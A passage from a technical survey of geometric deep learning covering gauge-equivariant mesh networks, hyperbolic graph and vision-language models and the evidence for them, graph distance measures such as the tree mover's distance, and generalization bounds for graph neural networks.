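where k gives the weight for each geodesic distance d. Closing a hand hardly changes the geodesic distances on its skin, so if x is the skin temperature, the filter's output at each point hardly changes either. A filter based on straight-line distance would start mixing the fingertips with the palm.

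Intrinsic filters have weaknesses too. If a scanner fuses two touching fingertips into one surface, the false connection shortens many geodesic distances. The filters also cannot distinguish an open hand from a fist, so they are a poor choice for reading sign language.

### Filters without a fixed direction

A filter that depends only on distance treats all directions alike, but one that finds vertical edges in an image must treat left and right differently. This is easy on a flat grid because "right" means the same direction at every pixel. On a curved surface, comparing directions at two points requires parallel transport, which carries an arrow along a path without turning it relative to the surface, and the result depends on the path.

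Suppose an arrow on the equator points north. If we carry it by parallel transport to the North Pole, down to the equator along a meridian 90 degrees further east, and back along the equator to its starting point, it ends up pointing east. So no choice of which direction counts as "right" at each point on the sphere can agree with parallel transport along every path.

Programs usually store a surface as a mesh of vertices joined into triangles. As *Mesh Neural Networks for SE(3)-Equivariant Hemodynamics Estimation on the Artery Wall* (2022) explains, a vertex has no obvious reference neighbour from which to measure angles. So the designer has to choose a reference direction at each vertex. Together, these choices are called a gauge, and the network's result should not depend on them.

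Taco Cohen, Max Welling and two colleagues provided a solution in *Gauge Equivariant Mesh CNNs* (2020). The features at a vertex are the coordinates of geometric quantities, such as arrows, in that vertex's own frame. One layer computes

x′_p = K_self x_p + Σ_{q∈N(p)} K(θ_pq) ρ_{q→p} x_q.

This is message passing with two additions. First, the matrix ρ_{q→p} transports the neighbour's feature into the frame at p. If the reference direction at p is 90 degrees anticlockwise from the one at q, an arrow with coordinates (1, 0) at q gets coordinates (0, −1) at p. Second, the weights K(θ_pq) depend on the neighbour's direction θ_pq.

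The layer must also give the same geometric answer if the designer turns the reference direction at p by any angle g. This requires

K(θ − g) = ρ_out(−g) K(θ) ρ_in(g),

where ρ_in and ρ_out rotate the coordinates of the input and output. Plain numbers such as temperatures have no direction, so if both input and output are plain numbers, the rotations do nothing and K has to be the same at every angle. To detect direction, the layer needs features that have a direction themselves.

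One permitted layer multiplies each neighbour's value by a unit arrow pointing towards that neighbour, then adds the results. If the temperature is 24 degrees to the east, 16 to the west and 20 to the north and south, the output is an arrow of length 8 pointing east. Changing the reference direction changes the arrow's coordinates but not the arrow itself. The reference direction can rotate independently at every vertex, whereas networks for molecules usually handle a single rotation of the whole object.

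*Geometric Deep Learning and Equivariant Neural Networks* (2021) shows that the harmonic network, a method for surfaces, is also a discrete version of gauge-equivariant convolution. The artery project uses the mesh method to estimate blood-flow quantities on the vessel wall.

### Why trees fit hyperbolic space

Hyperbolic space has constant negative curvature. In the hyperbolic plane with curvature −1, a circle of radius r has circumference 2π sinh r instead of 2πr. A circle of radius 10 therefore has a circumference of about 69,200, compared with 63 in the flat plane.

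The number of nodes in a tree also grows exponentially with depth. If every node has three children, there are 59,049 nodes at depth 10. If each level is drawn on a circle one unit further from the centre, each node at depth 10 has 1.17 units of circumference in the hyperbolic plane and 0.001 in the flat plane.

Distances between branches in hyperbolic space also resemble those in a tree, where the path from one branch to another goes through their common ancestor. Two points, each 10 units from the centre in perpendicular directions, are 14.1 units apart in the flat plane and 19.3 in the hyperbolic plane. If their branches meet at the root, the distance in the tree is 20.

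In *Shedding Light on Problems with Hyperbolic Graph Learning*, Katsman and Gilbert (2024) illustrate the problem with a tree that has a root and three children, each one step from the root. Any two children are 2 steps apart in the tree, but a flat drawing with edges of length 1 can separate all three by at most √3, about 1.73. In the hyperbolic plane with edges of length 10, the children are 19.7 apart, close to the distance of 20 along the edges. Rik Sarkar proved in 2011 that, for every finite tree, long enough edges bring the ratios between distances in the hyperbolic plane as close as desired to those in the tree.

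Many programs use the Poincaré ball, which represents all of hyperbolic space by the points inside a ball of radius 1. The distance between two points is

d(x, y) = arcosh(1 + 2‖x − y‖² / ((1 − ‖x‖²)(1 − ‖y‖²))).

The denominator becomes small near the edge, so distances there are large. Points at 0.9, 0.99 and 0.999 along one axis are 2.9, 5.3 and 7.6 units from the centre. This crowding limits how deep an embedded tree can be. At 40 units from the centre, the coordinate is so close to 1 that double-precision arithmetic rounds it to exactly 1, which is outside the space.

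Small regions of hyperbolic space are nearly flat. At curvature −1, the circumference of a circle of radius 0.1 is only 0.17 percent longer than that of a flat circle with the same radius. For a general curvature −c, the effect depends on √c times the radius, so a network set to negative curvature can still place its data in a region that is almost flat.

### One hyperbolic layer

A matrix cannot act directly on points of the ball because the result might fall outside it. The usual layer therefore works in the tangent space at the centre, which is flat:

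F(x) = exp₀(W log₀(x)), with log₀(x) = artanh(‖x‖) x/‖x‖ and exp₀(v) = tanh(‖v‖) v/‖v‖.

The point x = (0.8, 0) is 2.20 units from the centre. The logarithm maps it to the tangent vector (1.10, 0), whose length is half that distance because the ball's metric doubles lengths at the centre. If W turns vectors by 90 degrees and halves them, it gives (0, 0.55). The exponential map then returns (0, 0.5), which is 1.10 units from the centre, so the layer has turned the point by 90 degrees and halved its distance.

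Adding a bias also needs a special operation, because ordinary addition can give a point outside the ball, as in (0.8, 0) + (0.5, 0) = (1.3, 0). Möbius addition gives (0.93, 0) instead, whose hyperbolic distance from the centre is the sum of the two original points' distances. For points on different lines through the centre, the order of addition matters.

Alvarado (2026), in *What Survives Composition?*, points out that many such layers in a row may not do anything hyperbolic. If every layer uses the same centre, the logarithm at the start of each layer cancels the exponential at the end of the one before:

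F_L ∘ … ∘ F₁ = exp₀ ∘ W_L ⋯ W₁ ∘ log₀.

The same cancellation occurs if ordinary biases and nonlinearities act within the tangent space, so everything between the first logarithmic map and the last exponential map is an ordinary Euclidean network. Möbius biases or averages taken at other points generally prevent the cancellation.

The way a graph network averages its neighbours' states also matters. Alvarado considers two neighbours that are equally far from the centre, in perpendicular directions. If both are 10 units out, averaging them in the tangent space at the centre gives a point 7.07 units out. The midpoint of the geodesic between them is only about 0.88 units out, and it stays within about that distance however far out the two neighbours are. The geodesic midpoint looks like the better choice for finding a common ancestor, but taking midpoints repeatedly could erase details of the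 leaves that other tasks depend on.

### Mixed and learned geometries

Real networks often contain both tree-like parts and dense clusters or rings. One remedy is a product of hyperbolic, spherical and flat spaces. Each point then has a component in each space, and the squared distances add up:

d² = d²_hyperbolic + d²_spherical + d²_flat.

Some models learn the curvatures along with the weights, so training can make a space flatter or change the sign of its curvature.

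Wang, Ding and colleagues (2025), in *Adaptive Riemannian Graph Neural Networks*, let every node have its own metric. A small network looks at node i and its neighbours and outputs a positive weight g_ik for each feature k. The distance to node j is then

d_i(h_i, h_j) = √(Σ_k g_ik (h_ik − h_jk)²).

With weights of 4 and 1, differences of 3 and 4 give a distance of 7.2 instead of 5. Wang, Ding and colleagues report better results than earlier methods, whether or not neighbours tend to share a label. The geometric description is loose, however. Rescaling the axes by constants leaves a space flat, and because i and j use different weights, the distance from i to j can differ from the distance from j to i.

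### Early gains and weak baselines

Maximillian Nickel and Douwe Kiela started the modern interest in hyperbolic representations in 2017. They placed the nouns of WordNet, a database that orders words from general to specific, in a Poincaré ball and used distance to predict missing links between nouns and more general terms. According to Alvarado, five-dimensional hyperbolic embeddings had a mean average precision of 0.825, where 1 is a perfect ranking. Flat embeddings of the same dimension scored 0.024, and a flat method that uses translations scored 0.545.

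Those results concern known nouns embedded in very few dimensions. *Is the Geometry Doing the Work?* (Kim, Kim and Jang, 2026) cites later work in which high-dimensional flat embeddings represented similar trees competitively.

In 2019 Ines Chami and three colleagues introduced the hyperbolic graph convolutional network (HGCN) and reported large gains on tree-like graphs. Katsman and Gilbert found a bug in the published code for one of the flat baselines, a plain network that uses only the nodes' features and not the graph. Two lines of code squeezed all its features into a ball of radius 1. The table shows the effect of removing those lines. Link scores are the percentage of cases in which a model ranks a real edge above a false one, so guessing gives 50. Label scores are F1 scores, which combine precision and recall.

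| Task | HGCN | Plain network, original | Plain network, corrected | Best hyperbolic network |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Disease, links | 90.8 | 72.6 | 98.7 | 98.4 |
| Disease, node labels | 74.5 | 28.8 | 80.3 | 96.0 |
| Disease-M, links | 78.1 | 55.3 | 99.1 | 78.1 |
| Airport, links | 96.4 | 89.8 | 96.4 | 97.3 |
| Airport, node labels | 90.6 | 68.6 | 95.9 | 97.4 |

The corrected network equalled or beat HGCN on all five tasks without using the graph. Most of these tasks therefore could not be used to tell whether a network benefits from edges, let alone from curvature. Later papers reused the same experimental setup, including the weak baseline. The labels in the Disease dataset are an exception, where the best hyperbolic network remains well ahead.

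Katsman and Gilbert also built a test where hyperbolic geometry does help. Their tree has 1,111 nodes, with ten children per parent, and random features that contain no information about the edges. On link prediction, the plain network scored 54.4, a flat graph network 55.5 and the hyperbolic network HyboNet 68.4. When they made each node's features partly resemble its parent's, the plain network soon solved the task too.

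### Tree-likeness and the task

The standard measure of tree-likeness is Gromov's δ. Any four nodes can be divided into two pairs in three ways. Each division's total is the distance within one pair plus the distance within the other. The δ of those four nodes is half the difference between the largest and second-largest totals, and the δ of the graph is the maximum over all sets of four.

Every tree has δ = 0. In a ring of four nodes, the totals are 4, 2 and 2, so δ is 1. The corners of a 28 by 28 grid give totals of 108, 54 and 54, so the grid's δ is at least 27. To compare graphs of different sizes, researchers often use 2δ divided by the largest distance in the graph.

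δ is a coarse measure. A complete graph also has δ = 0, because its nodes are all equally far apart, like the leaves of a star. Katsman and Gilbert object that δ ignores node features, which were enough on their own to solve most of the tasks above, and gives all trees the same score however much they branch.

Naddeo, Linkerhägner and colleagues (2026) show in *Hyperbolic Graph Neural Networks Under the Microscope* that the benefit of hyperbolic space depends on the task as well as the graph. They trained networks to predict the distance between pairs of nodes in a tree of 781 nodes. In three dimensions, the hyperbolic networks made much smaller errors than the flat ones, but by 128 dimensions the difference had disappeared. On a grid of 784 nodes, the flat networks did better at every number of dimensions tested.

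Shuffling the target distances among the pairs removed the hyperbolic advantage, even though the tree still had δ = 0, and all the networks then had about the same error. On real graphs, hyperbolic networks were better at predicting links, which depends on distance, but most of their advantage vanished for node labels. Whether the correct answers follow distances in the graph explains more of the evidence than δ alone does, though a designer still has to judge whether they do.

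The results in *Hyperbolic Genome Embeddings* (Khan, Chlenski and Pe'er, 2025) also suggest that δ is a weak guide, since its correlations with the gain from hyperbolic geometry were only −0.35 and −0.21. δ was more informative in *A Unified Framework of Hyperbolic Graph Representation Learning Methods* (2026), which compared two-dimensional hyperbolic embeddings with flat ones on link prediction. Eight-dimensional flat embeddings beat most of the hyperbolic methods only on the least tree-like of three graphs.

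Designers who have chosen hyperbolic space can also use δ to set its curvature. In *Multi-Hop Reasoning for Question Answering with Hyperbolic Representations* (2025), choosing the curvature from each dataset's relative δ gave the best or nearly the best accuracy. With the curvature set to 10, the share of exactly correct answers fell to 2.21 percent on one dataset and 0.22 percent on another.

### Matched comparisons from 2025 and 2026

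The most informative experiments change the geometry and keep everything else the same. Khan and colleagues built hyperbolic and flat convolutional networks with matching architectures for DNA sequences, whose shared ancestry gives them a hidden tree structure. The hyperbolic networks outperformed the flat ones on 37 of 42 datasets. *Hyperbolic Manifold Constrained Tabular Neural Network* (2026) compares matched flat, spherical and negatively curved versions of a network for tabular data. The negatively curved version significantly outperformed the other two.

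Results are less consistent in reinforcement learning, in which an agent learns by trial and error. In *Outperforming 1000 Euclidean Layers With Hyperbolic Goal-Conditioned RL* (2026), hyperbolic agents had a higher average success rate on all eight tasks of the main comparison, with the largest relative gains in giant mazes. In one maze, a hyperbolic agent with 4 layers matched flat agents with 16 or 32. But on a task with a humanoid body, hyperbolic agents performed much worse than flat ones once the networks had 16 or more layers, and they improved as their curvature approached zero. Alvarado cites an earlier experiment in which a stabilised hyperbolic agent raised the score on one video game from 1.46 to 16.57 and lowered it on another from 5.86 to 5.20.

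The evidence is much weaker for vision-language models, which learn to match images with captions. Hyperbolic versions such as MERU and HyCoCLIP are meant to place general concepts near the centre and specific ones further out. They also give each caption a cone-shaped region that should contain the images it describes.

Kim and colleagues examined seven released models of this kind and found that all operate in a nearly flat part of the space. The largest value of √c times the radius was 0.37, where curvature stretches distances by about 2 percent. Many of the cones were so wide that almost anything would fall inside them. Lowering the curvature widens the cones, so training can satisfy the cone requirement without learning any order. The curvature also fell when they removed the requirement, so this shortcut is not the only cause of the low curvature.

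In *How Hyperbolic Are Hyperbolic Vision-Language Models?*, Byrman, Das and colleagues (2026) tested four methods at two sizes each. They plotted training curves for the smaller models, in which the curvature fell to its lowest permitted value within the first tenth of training. They then deleted the exponential map, the only step that makes these models hyperbolic. The smaller MERU model's average classification score went from 19.66 to 19.67 percent, and no model's average changed by more than 0.09 percentage points.

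That result left open whether curvature had helped during training, so they also trained flat versions from scratch with the same objectives. The flat versions had the better average in 6 of 8 classification comparisons and 7 of 8 retrieval comparisons. These results show that the models did not need hyperbolic space, but not that flat space is better, because the differences were small and each model was trained only once.

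A newer method may use the geometry more effectively. *Separating Angular Alignment from Radial Ordering in Hyperbolic Vision-Language Models* (2026) uses direction to match meanings and reserves the radius for encoding how specific they are. It reports consistent gains over flat and hyperbolic models, but the method also changes the training objective, so the gains alone do not show that curvature is responsible.

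Hyperbolic geometry has not yet shown a clear advantage in language models. According to the survey *Hyperbolic Large Language Models* (2025), most designs are hybrids that keep most of the network flat. In *HELM*, He, Anand and colleagues (2025) instead trained fully hyperbolic models with up to a billion parameters and compared them with flat models trained on the same 5 billion tokens of Wikipedia text. The table gives the average accuracy of both kinds of model on five multiple-choice tests.

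| Model type and size | Flat, % correct | Hyperbolic, % correct |
|---|---|---|
| Dense, 115 million parameters | 23.3 | 24.0 |
| Mixture of experts, 120 million | 22.8 | 24.2 |
| Mixture of experts, 1 billion | 23.9 | 24.9 |

The hyperbolic models scored higher each time. But one of the tests has five options per question and the others generally have four, so random guessing would score about 24 percent on average. The models scored close to that, so their results are weak evidence about whether curvature improves reasoning.

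Predicting the next word is a more sensitive test for small models. *RiLM* (2026) compares flat and hyperbolic versions of a small model with a 10,000-word vocabulary. The flat version had a perplexity, a measure of how badly a model predicts text, of 341.8, and the hyperbolic version had 345.8. The hyperbolic result varied far more between training runs, with a standard deviation of 16.0 compared with 0.5, though one bad run accounted for much of that variation.

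## Distances between graphs and guarantees for unseen graphs

Shortest paths and geodesics measure the distance between two points in a single graph or surface. Any claim about a network's output on a graph outside its training data also requires a distance between whole graphs.

A test score is an average, so a network that classifies 95 percent of held-out molecules correctly may still misclassify a particular new one. *Tree Mover's Distance* (Chuang and Jegelka, 2022) cites a result that a large enough graph network can fit its training data and still give arbitrary answers on neighbourhoods absent from that data. A guarantee for a particular graph therefore needs both the distance to a graph with a known answer and a limit on how fast the network's output can change with distance.

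### Edit distance

Graph edit distance is the smallest number of edits that turn one graph into a copy of another. *Revisiting the Generalization of Neural Graph Edit Distance Models* (2026) defines an edit as inserting, deleting or relabeling a node, or inserting or deleting an edge. Inserting one edge turns a path of three nodes into a triangle, so their distance is 1. Only isomorphic graphs have distance 0. The Weisfeiler-Leman test cannot distinguish the carbon skeletons of decalin and bicyclopentyl, but their edit distance is 4.

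Computing the edit distance is NP-hard, and so is approximating it to arbitrary relative accuracy. Researchers train neural networks to predict it, but some of these networks need examples with known edit sequences. According to *GRAIL* (2025), such examples can be obtained only for graphs of about ten nodes.

Edit distance also assigns the same cost to changes with very different effects. In *GEDAN*, Leonardi, Orsi and colleagues (2025) argue that structural and functional distances rarely match in real data, and they train a network to learn the cost of each edit.

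Graph networks also respond more to some edits than to others. Suppose every node starts with the value 1 and adds its neighbours' values to its own in each of two rounds, and the network then sums all the values. The output is the sum of (1 + d)² over all nodes, where d is a node's number of neighbours. Adding an edge between the ends of a three-node path raises the output by 10, from 17 to 27. Adding an edge between two nodes that have ten neighbours each raises it by 46.

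### Comparing tables of distances

The Gromov-Hausdorff and Gromov-Wasserstein distances compare the distances between nodes in one graph with those in another. For an ordinary graph, the distance between two nodes is usually the length of the shortest path between them.

The Gromov-Hausdorff distance pairs up the nodes so that every node in either graph has at least one partner, then takes half the largest disagreement:

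d_GH(G, H) = ½ min_R max |d_G(u, u′) − d_H(v, v′)|.

The maximum is over all pairs (u, v) and (u′, v′) in the pairing R. The ends of the path are 2 steps apart, but any two nodes of the triangle are 1 step apart. The largest disagreement is therefore 1, and the distance is ½. A single badly matched pair can determine the distance, however well the other nodes match.

The Gromov-Wasserstein distance uses an average instead. Facundo Mémoli introduced it in 2011 as a refinement of the Gromov-Hausdorff distance, according to Hohmeier, Fraiman and Moosmüller (2026), in *k-Nearest Neighbors in Gromov–Wasserstein Space*. The nodes of each graph share a total weight of 1 equally, and a transport plan π specifies how much of node u's weight goes to node v. The distance is

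GW_p(G, H) = min_π ( Σ |d_G(u, u′) − d_H(v, v′)|^p π(u, v) π(u′, v′) )^(1/p).

For the path and the triangle with p = 2, the best plan matches the nodes one to one. The graphs then differ on only two of the nine ordered pairs of nodes, the two formed by the path's ends. The difference is 1 for each, so the distance is √(2/9), or about 0.47.

In a connected graph, an edge is a pair of nodes at distance 1, so two graphs with matching tables of distances are isomorphic. But the tables do not include node features, so both distances are zero for two molecules with the same skeleton and different elements. The fused Gromov-Wasserstein distance corrects this by adding a term for differences in features.

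Both distances are NP-hard to compute in general. Seyedi, Candelieri and colleagues (2025) explain in *Gromov-Wasserstein and optimal transport* that computing the Gromov-Wasserstein distance is a quadratic assignment problem, because the penalty for matching node u with node v depends on all the other matches. Gradient descent finds an approximate plan for n nodes in time of order n³ log n, but it can stop at a plan that is only locally optimal. Seyedi and colleagues reduce this risk by starting from several different plans.

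Hohmeier and colleagues prove a guarantee for a classifier that needs only these distances and gives a new graph the most common label among its k nearest labelled graphs. If k grows with the number n of labelled graphs but k/n tends to zero, then for any distribution of graphs, the classifier's expected error approaches the lowest possible error. The theorem gives no rate of convergence, and it applies to the exact distance, which programs usually have to approximate.

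### Tree mover's distance

Ching-Yao Chuang and Stefanie Jegelka designed the tree mover's distance to measure the differences that message passing can detect. Its calculation has three steps.

The first is to unfold each node's neighbourhood into a tree. The node is the root, its neighbours are the root's children, and each child's neighbours, including its parent, form the next level. At depth 3, the root for an end node of the path has one child, which has two children. The root for the path's middle node has two children with one child each, and the root for any node of the triangle has two children with two children each.

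Next, the method compares trees. If the deeper of two trees T and T′ has depth L, their distance is

TD(T, T′) = ‖x − x′‖ + w(L) · OT(subtrees of T, subtrees of T′).

Here x and x′ are the features of the roots, and w(L) is a weight for that depth. OT, short for optimal transport, is the smallest total TD over all ways of pairing one root's subtrees with the other's. If one root has fewer subtrees, blank trees (single nodes whose features are all zero) make up the difference.

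Finally, the method pairs the trees of all nodes in one graph with those in the other so that the total distance between paired trees is as small as possible, again using blank trees if one graph has fewer nodes. This minimum total is the tree mover's distance.

Suppose all nodes in the path and the triangle have the feature 1, and all the weights are 1. At depth 1 every tree is the same single node, so the distance is zero. At depth 2 the distance depends on the numbers of neighbours, which are 1, 2 and 1 in the path and 2, 2 and 2 in the triangle. Each end of the path lacks one child, and matching a blank tree with that child adds 1, so the distance is 1 + 0 + 1 = 2. At depth 3 the missing child has two children of its own, so each end adds 3. The middle node's two subtrees each lack one leaf, so the middle node adds 2.

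| Depth of trees | One end | Middle | Other end | Distance from the triangle |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 2 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 2 |
| 3 | 3 | 2 | 3 | 8 |
| 4 | 9 | 6 | 9 | 24 |

The ring of six identical nodes and the two separate triangles have a tree mover's distance of zero at every depth, because each node in either graph unfolds into the same tree. Chuang and Jegelka prove that if L rounds of the Weisfeiler-Leman test distinguish two graphs, their distance at depth L + 1 is positive. The tree mover's distance is therefore a pseudometric that is zero only between graphs the test cannot distinguish. The one exception is that adding an isolated node whose features are all zero produces a graph at distance zero from the original, because that node is identical to a blank tree.

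This distance takes polynomial time to compute. In Chuang and Jegelka's measurements, one pair took an average of 0.34 seconds for molecules of about 30 nodes and 32 seconds for proteins of about 284 nodes. At those speeds, comparing every pair in a set of 1,000 graphs would take about two days for the molecules and six months for the proteins.

| Distance | What it compares | Exact computation | Different graphs at distance zero | Path and triangle |
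|---|---|---|---|---|
| Graph edit | Nodes and edges, by the number of changes | NP-hard | None | 1 |
| Gromov-Hausdorff | Tables of distances, by the largest disagreement | NP-hard | Connected graphs that differ only in node features | ½ |
| Gromov-Wasserstein | Tables of distances, by the average disagreement | NP-hard | Connected graphs that differ only in node features | 0.47 |
| Tree mover's | Unfolded neighbourhoods | Polynomial time | Graphs the Weisfeiler-Leman test cannot distinguish | 2 at depth 2 |

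### From a distance to a guarantee

For a graph isomorphism network h with L rounds of message passing, Chuang and Jegelka prove that

|h(G) − h(H)| ≤ K · TMD(G, H).

TMD is the tree mover's distance at depth L + 1, and K is the product of the Lipschitz constants of the network's L + 1 learned functions, one for each round and one for the final output.

The proof follows the construction of the trees. Before the first round, two nodes' states differ by exactly the distance between their features. In each round a node adds up its neighbours' states, and the difference between two such sums is at most the total difference over any pairing of the neighbours, including the pairing that makes this total smallest. The learned function then multiplies this difference by at most its Lipschitz constant. The same argument applies to the final sum over all nodes. Blank trees stand for absent neighbours,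 so the argument also requires each learned function to return zero when its input is zero.

The weights w have to match the number of times the network counts each node. Two rounds count a node's own feature once, its neighbours' features twice and their neighbours' features once. These counts are a row of Pascal's triangle, and the weights 2 and ½ reproduce them as 1, 2 and 2 × ½ = 1. With these weights, the costs for the path and the triangle are 4, 2 and 4, so their distance is 10. The simple network that gave 17 and 27 has K = 1, and its outputs differ by exactly 10, so the inequality cannot be tightened in general.

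Now let H be the training graph nearest to a new graph G. Suppose that the network's error on H is e, and that the correct answer f changes by at most C times the distance. By the triangle inequality,

|h(G) − f(G)| ≤ |h(G) − h(H)| + |h(H) − f(H)| + |f(H) − f(G)| ≤ (K + C) · TMD(G, H) + e.

A designer can limit K, but C depends on the task. Medicinal chemists use the term "activity cliff" for two similar molecules with very different effects, and C is large when the task is to predict those effects. For some tasks, such as counting triangles, no C is large enough, because the ring of six and the two triangles are at distance zero but have different counts. Without C, the guarantee is only that the network will give G and H similar outputs, even though the correct outputs may be very different.

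There is some evidence that labels follow the tree mover's distance. On MUTAG, a set of molecules labelled by whether they cause mutations, a classifier using only this distance was right 92.2 percent of the time, compared with 89.4 percent for a graph isomorphism network. On NCI1, the classifier was right 84.8 percent of the time, compared with 82.7 percent for the network and 86.4 percent for a method based on the fused Gromov-Wasserstein distance.

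K can make the guarantee useless even if C is small. If each of the three learned functions in a two-round network has a Lipschitz constant of 10, then K is 1,000. Suppose positive scores mean "toxic" and the network gives H a score of 5. The bound guarantees the same classification only for graphs within a distance of 0.005 from H. But if all nodes have the feature 1, adding a single edge produces a graph at least 6 away from the original.

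The distance may still help to predict where a network will do worse. For a move from a source distribution S to a target distribution T, Chuang and Jegelka adapt an earlier bound:

error on T ≤ error on S + 2K · W₁(S, T) + λ.

W₁ is the smallest average tree mover's distance achievable by matching graphs from one distribution to graphs from the other, and it can be estimated without labels. λ is the lowest total error that any single model can have on S and T, and determining it requires labels from T.

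They trained networks to predict whether chemicals cause cancer in one of four groups of rodents (male or female, mice or rats) and tested them on the other three. The drop in accuracy correlated with W₁ at 0.71, compared with 0.49 for a rival distance that does not compare whole trees. There were only twelve combinations of training and test groups, but correlations were also high in tests where the graphs differed in size.

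### How many graphs cover the space

A general bound on the error for new graphs has to account for every graph that might occur. The covering number κ(ε) is the smallest number of graphs such that every possible graph is within ε of at least one of them. For points in a d-dimensional cube, the covering number is about ε^(−d), the same count that leads to the curse of dimensionality.

Vasileiou, Jegelka and colleagues (2025), in *Survey on Generalization Theory for Graph Neural Networks*, describe how to turn a covering number into a bound. Choose a distance for which the networks are Lipschitz and κ(ε) is finite. Then divide the labelled graphs into m cells, small enough that the loss varies by less than s within each cell. With probability at least 1 − δ, the average loss on N training graphs differs from the expected loss by at most

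s + M √((2m ln 2 + 2 ln(1/δ)) / N),

where M is the largest possible loss. With M = 1, δ = 0.05 and 10,000 training graphs, the second term is 0.12 for 100 cells. For 10,000 cells it is 1.18, which is no information about a loss that cannot exceed 1. Smaller cells reduce s but increase m.

The most general result in the survey is Ron Levie's from 2023, which covers graphs of every size at once. It uses the cut distance, which aligns two graphs and finds the groups of nodes between which their connections differ most, as a share of all possible connections. For small ε and any c > 1, Levie's bound is

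κ(ε) ≤ 2^(k²), with k = 2^(2c/ε²) rounded up.

At ε = ½ this is already more than 2^65,536, a number with almost 20,000 digits. The resulting bound holds for any distribution of graphs and tends to zero as N grows, but so slowly that no real data set is large enough to make it useful.

The cut distance also places all large sparse graphs close to a graph with no edges. A ring of 1,000 nodes has 0.2 percent of the possible edges, so its distance from the empty graph is about 0.002. *A Graphop Analysis of Graph Neural Networks on Sparse Graphs* (2026) proves a generalization bound with a distance better suited to such graphs. The covering number under this distance is finite, but nobody has an explicit bound on it.

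Earlier work by Vasileiou and colleagues obtains much smaller numbers by fixing the number of nodes n and leaving out node features. If the Weisfeiler-Leman test sorts these graphs into m_n classes, then m_n/(k + 1) graphs are enough to cover them at a radius of 4k. There are 1,044 different graphs with seven nodes, so with k = 3 a cover needs at most 261 of them. With 10,000 training graphs and two possible labels, the second term of the bound is then at most 0.27. There are about 12 million graphs with ten nodes, and if the test distinguished all of them, the same term would be 29. For some restricted families of graphs, the cover shrinks exponentially as the radius grows. The survey describes experiments in which these bounds came close to the real test error.

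Stronger assumptions about the data lead to better rates. If every graph is a random sample from one of a few templates, the expected squared gap between training and true loss falls in proportion to 1/N, and the bound also improves as the graphs get larger. But real graphs need not come from a few templates, and the bound doubles with each additional template.

For predictions about the nodes of one large random graph, *A theory of inductive node-level generalization from a single large graph* (2026) covers the set of possible networks instead of the set of graphs, so the logarithm of the covering number is roughly the number of parameters times log n. It describes covering numbers as generally suboptimal, but uses them because sharper methods do not handle random graphs.

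### When more expressive networks generalize worse

A network that can distinguish more graphs needs a finer distance, which can put new graphs further from the training graphs. *Graph Representational Learning* (Maskey, Paolino and colleagues, 2025) studies this with variants of the tree mover's distance. One variant adds to each node's features the number of short cycles that contain it. With triangle counts, for example, the distance between the ring of six and the two triangles is no longer zero. This separation is necessary if the label depends on triangles. Otherwise, it makes a training example of one graph less informative about the other, with no benefit.

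Their bound depends on the test graph that is worst covered by the training set:

ξ = max over test graphs G of min over training graphs H of d(G, H).

They assume that the probability of each label is a Lipschitz function of the graph, with constant C. In simplified form, with high probability,

test error ≤ training error + O(complexity / N^(2α) + C·ξ), with α < ¼.

The training error here also counts correct answers with too small a margin. The complexity term grows with the network's width, the size of its weights and the largest number of neighbours any node has. Because 2α is less than ½, halving this term takes more than four times as much data. Extra features irrelevant to the label can increase both terms.

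To test this, Maskey and colleagues generated random graphs and labelled each one by whether its total number of three- and four-node cycles was above or below the median. The table gives their results for one type of random graph. Every network classified more than 99 percent of the training graphs correctly.

| Network, from least to most expressive | Test accuracy, % |
|---|---|
| Ordinary message passing | 84.9 |
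| With counts of cycles up to length 3 | 86.6 |
| With counts of cycles up to length 4 | 97.9 |
| With counts of cycles up to length 7 | 96.6 |
| Subgraph network | 86.2 |
| Local 2-GNN | 85.4 |
| Local folklore 2-GNN | 84.5 |

The three most expressive networks did about as badly as ordinary message passing. But they had to learn to count cycles, while the network with cycles up to length 4 was given the counts that determine the label. It is fairer to compare that network with the one given cycles up to length 7, because both had the necessary counts. In that comparison, the unnecessary expressivity lowered the score by only 1.3 points, about twice the standard deviation of either result.

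On real molecules, accuracy fell as test graphs got further from the training set, as the theory predicts. The bound was about 10⁴, compared with 10¹⁶ for an older type of bound. Since an error rate cannot exceed 1, neither is a usable estimate, and Maskey and colleagues recommend their bound only as a qualitative guide. The error is also not necessarily larger where the bound is larger.

### Keeping different graphs apart

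The Lipschitz guarantee prevents a network from exaggerating small differences between graphs, but it allows the network to shrink large ones almost to nothing. Some networks that match the Weisfeiler-Leman test in theory give two different graphs outputs so similar that 32-bit arithmetic cannot distinguish them. *Improving fine-grained expressivity of graph neural networks*, Yonatan Sverdlov's doctoral thesis, which appeared online in November 2026, addresses this with a two-sided condition:

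c · d(G, H) ≤ ‖F(G) − F(H)‖ ≤ C · d(G, H), with c > 0.

F(G) is the list of numbers with which the network represents the graph, and C is now a property of the network.

Sums of smooth messages violate the lower bound. Suppose one node's neighbours have the values 0.01 and −0.01, another's are both 0, and the message is the square of the value. The smallest total distance between matched neighbours is 0.02, but the sums of the messages differ by only 0.0002. With values ten times smaller, the ratio of the message difference to the matching distance is also ten times smaller, so no positive c satisfies the bound in every case.

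Sverdlov and three colleagues first published FSW-GNN, a network that replaces the sum over neighbours' states, in 2025. It projects the states onto several directions, sorts the results along each direction, and records the sorted values through a kind of Fourier transform. They prove that a wide enough network with N rounds satisfies both inequalities for the tree mover's distance, for almost every choice of parameters, on graphs with at most N nodes and features from a closed and bounded set that excludes zero. The upper constant C can still be large, so the weakness of the one-sided guarantee remains.

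The practical benefit was clearest when information had to travel across many edges. On three label-copying tasks like those Di Giovanni and colleagues used to study over-squashing, FSW-GNN was the only network tested that kept 100 percent accuracy at every distance up to 15 edges. It began to fail beyond about 20. FSW-GNN had mixed results when classifying nodes in nine standard data sets. On Wisconsin, a network of web pages, it scored 81.6 percent and an ordinary GCN scored 45.9. On Squirrel, a network of Wikipedia articles, it scored 36.4 percent, while a related network that also sorts its messages scored 74.7. The best published methods outperformed FSW-GNN on all nine data sets.

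## Networks that respect rotations in three dimensions

A molecular graph records which atoms share a bond but not where the atoms are. Bending a molecule leaves its graph unchanged but changes its energy, so a network that predicts energies also needs the atoms' positions. The axes used to write those positions as coordinates are arbitrary, so the predicted energy must not depend on them.

### Energies and forces

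Chemists usually calculate a molecule's energy with density functional theory, whose computing time grows with the cube of the number of electrons. Networks trained on such calculations give similar answers with far less computation. They are often used to simulate how atoms move, which requires calculating the force on every atom at each of thousands to millions of small steps.

Let X be the positions of all the atoms and R a rotation of the whole molecule. The energy must be invariant and the forces equivariant:

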